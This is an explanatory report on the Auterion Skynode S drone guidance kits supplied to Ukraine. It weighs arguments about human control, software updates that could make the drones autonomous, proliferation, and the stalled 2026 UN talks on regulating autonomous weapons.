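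Jamming makes the question more pressing because a swarm that needs approval for each strike must keep a working link to its operator, and front-line drones often lose theirs. Designers can make the drones wait until the link returns or have the operator approve strikes before launch. They could also let the drones choose their own targets, which would remove the need for a link but make the swarm an autonomous weapon.

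An Auterion representative told Rozouvan in April 2026 that the drones Ukraine is due to receive from the joint venture with Airlogix would be able to run Nemyx. The planned update to add swarming to the Shrikes needs no new hardware, though Auterion did not name Nemyx when it announced the plan. The 33,000 kits of 2025 use the same Skynode S board, so any still unused when the update arrives could probably take a similar one. Auterion has not publicly committed to providing it for them.

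There appears to be no public evidence that Ukrainian forces have used Nemyx in combat. CSIS described swarming in Ukraine in 2025 as still limited to small experiments, and in July 2026 Meier was still promising Shrike operators "a path to swarming tomorrow". If the update comes, a drone built as a semi-autonomous weapon could become an autonomous one without any visible change, depending on what the new software allows it to choose.

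## The arguments over fielding such drones in large numbers

Hardly anyone has argued publicly for or against these 33,000 kits specifically. Meier has defended Skynode S, but mainly in June 2024, a year before the Pentagon's order became public. The analysts, campaigners and governments in this debate were discussing guided or autonomous weapons in general, and some of their arguments do not apply well to a kit that follows a target chosen by a pilot.

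### Human choice and accuracy

Defenders of guidance point out that a person still picks the target. They argue that the software makes the drone more likely to hit it and less likely to explode somewhere else. If they are right, guided drones leave the decision to attack with a human and endanger fewer bystanders.

Meier made the first two points about Skynode S in the 2024 interview that UNDEF reposted. The third is an inference, with some support from a CSIS study of Ukrainian drones in general, which found that guided attacks often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That would mean at most one stray drone for each target destroyed, compared with seven or eight without guidance. But many stray drones crash harmlessly, and there seem to be no public figures on whether guided drones harm fewer civilians.

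Accuracy also doesn't help if the pilot marks the wrong target. If pilots misidentify 2 percent of their targets, a thousand launches would hit three wrong targets at a 15 percent hit rate and fifteen at a 75 percent hit rate. Mistakes would make up 2 percent of hits in both cases, because guidance makes an attack on a wrong target more likely to hit but doesn't make such attacks more common.

The main objection is that nobody can call off a strike after the drone loses its radio link. CSIS's Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that Ukrainian forces want a human to be able to stop a strike. She was talking mainly about drones that could find targets themselves. But a kit that works without a radio link cannot meet that standard once the link is lost, which is the situation armies buy it for. An unguided drone that loses its link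 will usually miss, so many of the extra hits that guidance provides are ones nobody could have stopped.

The software also cannot take over the pilot's judgement. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that current systems can tell a tank from a person, but that the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". In one case she described to Nover, software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people involved concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

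Supporters can reply that armies lawfully use artillery shells and fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can recall either. This is a good answer to the complaint about recall. They can also partly answer Bondar's point about vision, because with the kit the pilot, not the software, decides whether a figure on the screen is a soldier. There is still a risk that something changes between lock and impact.

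How serious that risk is depends on the target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which deals with autonomous weapons and not with guidance kits, distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, from objects that are military only because of how they are being used, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while before returning to civilian use. A tank marked 30 seconds ago is almost certainly still a lawful target, so the comparison with shells works well for it. A bus or a pickup truck may no longer be one, and the comparison works poorly for a soldier, who may have been wounded or have surrendered in that time.

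Accountability is simpler with the kit than with a weapon that chooses its own targets, because investigators can ask who marked the target and why. It is harder to establish when the lock slips onto something else, because the pilot didn't choose what the drone hit. The fault could lie with the software, the commander who allowed its use near a busy road, or the pilot who locked on in bad conditions. At a September 2026 meeting in Geneva, the French delegate listed the practical side of accountability among the questions experts still had to work out, according to a United Nations machine transcript.

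### Software updates and limits on hardware

A second argument is that rules based on equipment will fail, because software can later enable hardware sold for guidance to select targets. Its first premise is that Skynode S is a general-purpose computer. Meier called Auterion's system "the Android of drones", complete with an app store. At a Pentagon hackathon in Poland, teams from more than a dozen companies and universities wrote navigation apps for it and tested them on real drones.

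The next premise is that recognition software is easy to get. Much of Ukraine's visual AI draws on open-source programs such as YOLOv8, the Kyiv Independent reported. The final premise is that nobody can tell from a circuit board what software it will run later. A ban on certain boards would therefore either outlaw ordinary small computers or fail to cover the weapons it was meant to stop.

Bondar came close to making this case about Ukrainian drones generally, though no one appears to have made it about the Pentagon's kits. She told Nover that a builder can put a recognition model on one chip and an autonomous flight model on another, and that the result "can be autonomous". Ukrainian forces don't allow this because the software makes too many mistakes.

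That restraint may not last. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Walrus said both sides could already build such weapons, and he expected wider use within 18 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Another National Guard programmer, Jack, thought nobody had made full autonomy reliable at scale. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces said the software still missed tanks that human pilots could see. All three described technical limits, which developers are working to remove.

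The reply is that the law of war mostly regulates what a weapon does and how people use it, so it matters little that a software update leaves the board unchanged. The UN expert group's working definition of an autonomous weapon depends on capability, so a drone would meet it once an update let it choose targets. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. Ukraine is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

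Such reviews probably would not reliably catch an update. The American delegate told the September meeting that the expert group had run out of time to agree on "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed". France also said the group's report did not cover reviews of modified systems. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, accepted the report's paragraph on legal reviews only as far as its existing obligations go, according to a second United Nations transcript.

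A software update that helps the drone keep tracking a truck in shadow probably needs no new legal review, but one that lets it attack any truck it finds clearly does. An update that lets the drone search for a truck it has lost is harder to classify, because its developers might describe it as only an improvement to the tracker.

It is also unclear who would notice a software change that called for a new legal review. The Pentagon bought the 2025 kits, Auterion writes the software and Ukrainian units use it. Ukraine must review any changed weapon it adopts, but its lawyers can review only the changes they are told about, and because the system is open, other developers can add software too. The argument that equipment limits would fail is probably right, but legal review could miss the same software changes. To prevent that, any change to how a drone finds or re-finds a target would have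 to trigger a new review.

### Cheap weapons and more users

Guidance also makes precise weapons available to more people. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying took extensive practice. The modules are cheap, and the drones that carry them are cheaper than missiles. The argument is that skill and money used to limit who could make precise attacks, and that guidance loosens both limits for armed groups and criminals as well as armies.

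CSIS presents the short training time as an advantage for Ukraine, which has too few soldiers. But the ICRC's working paper warns that armed groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and that criminals or terrorists might use them. In 2025, a General Assembly committee expressed a similar concern about proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". Both were discussing autonomous weapons, but low cost and easy training are just as relevant to guidance that follows a chosen target.

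However, cheap Ukrainian modules existed before the Pentagon's order. The American-funded kit cost about $1,515, more than 20 times as much as The Fourth Law's $70 module, so a group seeking an easy way to build guided drones would be unlikely to start with Auterion. An enemy may also learn little from captured kits. CSIS found that drone hardware can be copied within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy.

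The argument that somebody else already sells something similar is convincing for one contract but less so for the whole market. Every supplier can make it, and the modules will spread even if each supplier is right. Large orders also pay for factories, tested software and trained instructors, which make the next order easier.

Short training also weakens the claim that a human choice of target keeps these weapons under control, because that control depends on the operator's judgment. CSIS's figure of 30 minutes to a day covers learning to operate the drone, not learning to tell a soldier from a civilian through a poor camera or to know when the law forbids an attack. An army can teach those things separately, but a group that got its drones on the black market probably won't.

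### A duty to supply

In the 2024 interview, Meier defended selling to armed forces by saying there is "a moral obligation to not withhold our technology from defense". When he began working on autonomous drones in 2008, he was thinking about disaster recovery and flying in cities. He said the world had since become more dangerous, and that freedoms people take for granted need protection. He argued that if Auterion makes the best operating system for drones, it would be wrong to hold it back, "even from lethal applications".

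The argument for supplying this technology holds only if the customer is defending something worth defending, the technology makes a real difference, and supplying it does not do greater harm elsewhere. Many people would readily accept the first condition for Ukraine in 2024. The second is less certain because nobody outside the company has published a hit rate for Skynode S.

This argument is also hard to reconcile with the reply about cheap Ukrainian modules. If those modules do much the same job, Auterion's kits add little to proliferation, but withholding them would also do Ukraine little harm. Both views can still be true, because an army at war needs tens of thousands of working units quickly and a small armed group does not. A big order could therefore matter a great deal to Ukraine while adding little to what such groups can already get.

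A more serious objection is that a duty to supply defenders doesn't determine which functions to supply. Meier evidently thought it right to withhold one, the choice of targets. But if Russia began to use drones that choose targets, his reasoning about the best technology would seem to apply to those too. He could sensibly answer that a company may refuse to build a weapon it cannot trust, but that answer would weaken as the weapons became more reliable. Unlike Meier, who thought it wrong to withhold technology from defence, the American AI company Anthropic came into conflict with the Pentagon by refusing to remove guardrails against autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, according to Euromaidan Press.

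Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who backs a venture making AI-guided drones for Ukraine, has made a larger claim than Meier did. He suggested that AI weapons might one day end large ground invasions, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. Newser pointed out that Richard Gatling made a similar prediction about his rapid-fire gun. One developer in the report was less hopeful, saying "I think we created the monster" and admitting to not knowing where it would lead. Neither Schmidt nor the developer was talking about the Auterion contract.

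### What governments and campaigners want

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general law of war applies to them. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature. Earlier drafts of the expert group's text included the restriction on targets, but it was gone by the summer of 2026. The ICRC still urged states to keep the remaining text and start negotiating from it in 2027.

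On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly appealed for negotiations. In November, Guterres again called for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots asked states to negotiate the draft into a binding instrument.

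Russia considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate said in September that he saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that states should decide for themselves how humans control such weapons. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. This resembles the accuracy argument for guidance kits but extends it to weapons that choose their own targets.

The United States and Israel also oppose binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. In September the American delegate praised the expert group's text and asked for more time to work out how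 existing law applies.

Ukraine was not among the seven states that led the push for a treaty in November, nor among the opponents that Reuters named. Its domestic policy is clearer. Bondar told Nover that Ukraine has no regulation limiting military AI because it needs something effective against Russian forces. A non-binding white paper from Ukraine's digital ministry promises to respect international law and not to limit military AI. Ukraine has an obvious reason to be wary of limits that Russia would refuse.

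### The votes and the Geneva conference

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have supported action on autonomous weapons since 2023. The first resolution on them passed that December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

Later votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, were similar. In 2024, 161 states voted in favour, 3 voted against and 13 abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions in 2025. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

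These resolutions are not binding. States have done the detailed work in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The convention's expert group adopted a report in September 2026, but Austria complained that a few delegations had made far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

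The convention's Seventh Review Conference began on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early morning of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Reuters reported that about 100 states supported binding rules.

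They did not get it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the wording weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer a promise of a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account isn't neutral, but the Associated Press reported the same result.

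States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the AP report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for starting treaty negotiations, which states now look certain to miss.

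Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty must now look outside the convention. The General Assembly is one possibility, since no single state can veto its resolutions. South Africa, South Korea and India had warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A treaty made elsewhere could be stronger, but the United States could stay out of it, and so could Russia, which is fighting the war in which these drones are most common.

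### Whether any proposal would cover the kit

The main proposals would regulate autonomous weapons, and a kit that only follows a target its operator has chosen isn't one, so none of them would cover it. Even the ICRC's proposed ban on attacking people would apply only to autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, not to a drone locked onto a soldier whom the pilot marked.

A rule aimed at the kit would have to cover what the drone does after a person has chosen the target. It could, for instance, limit how long a drone may fly without a link to its operator, or let it stay locked on after losing the link only if the target is military by nature. No government seems to have proposed such a rule. A broadly worded version would also restrict the Javelin and other missiles that many countries already own, which is probably reason enough for most of them to avoid it.

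Even if the kit counted as an autonomous weapon, the expert group's text might make little difference to its use. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the text to permit autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, without requiring constant direct human control. Following a marked truck for half a minute would easily fit that reading.

For now, the general law of war covers the kit. The pilot must have good reason to believe the target is military and must take precautions to spare civilians. An update that let the drones choose targets would bring them within the scope of the Geneva talks, but Ukraine could receive such an update well before 2028.
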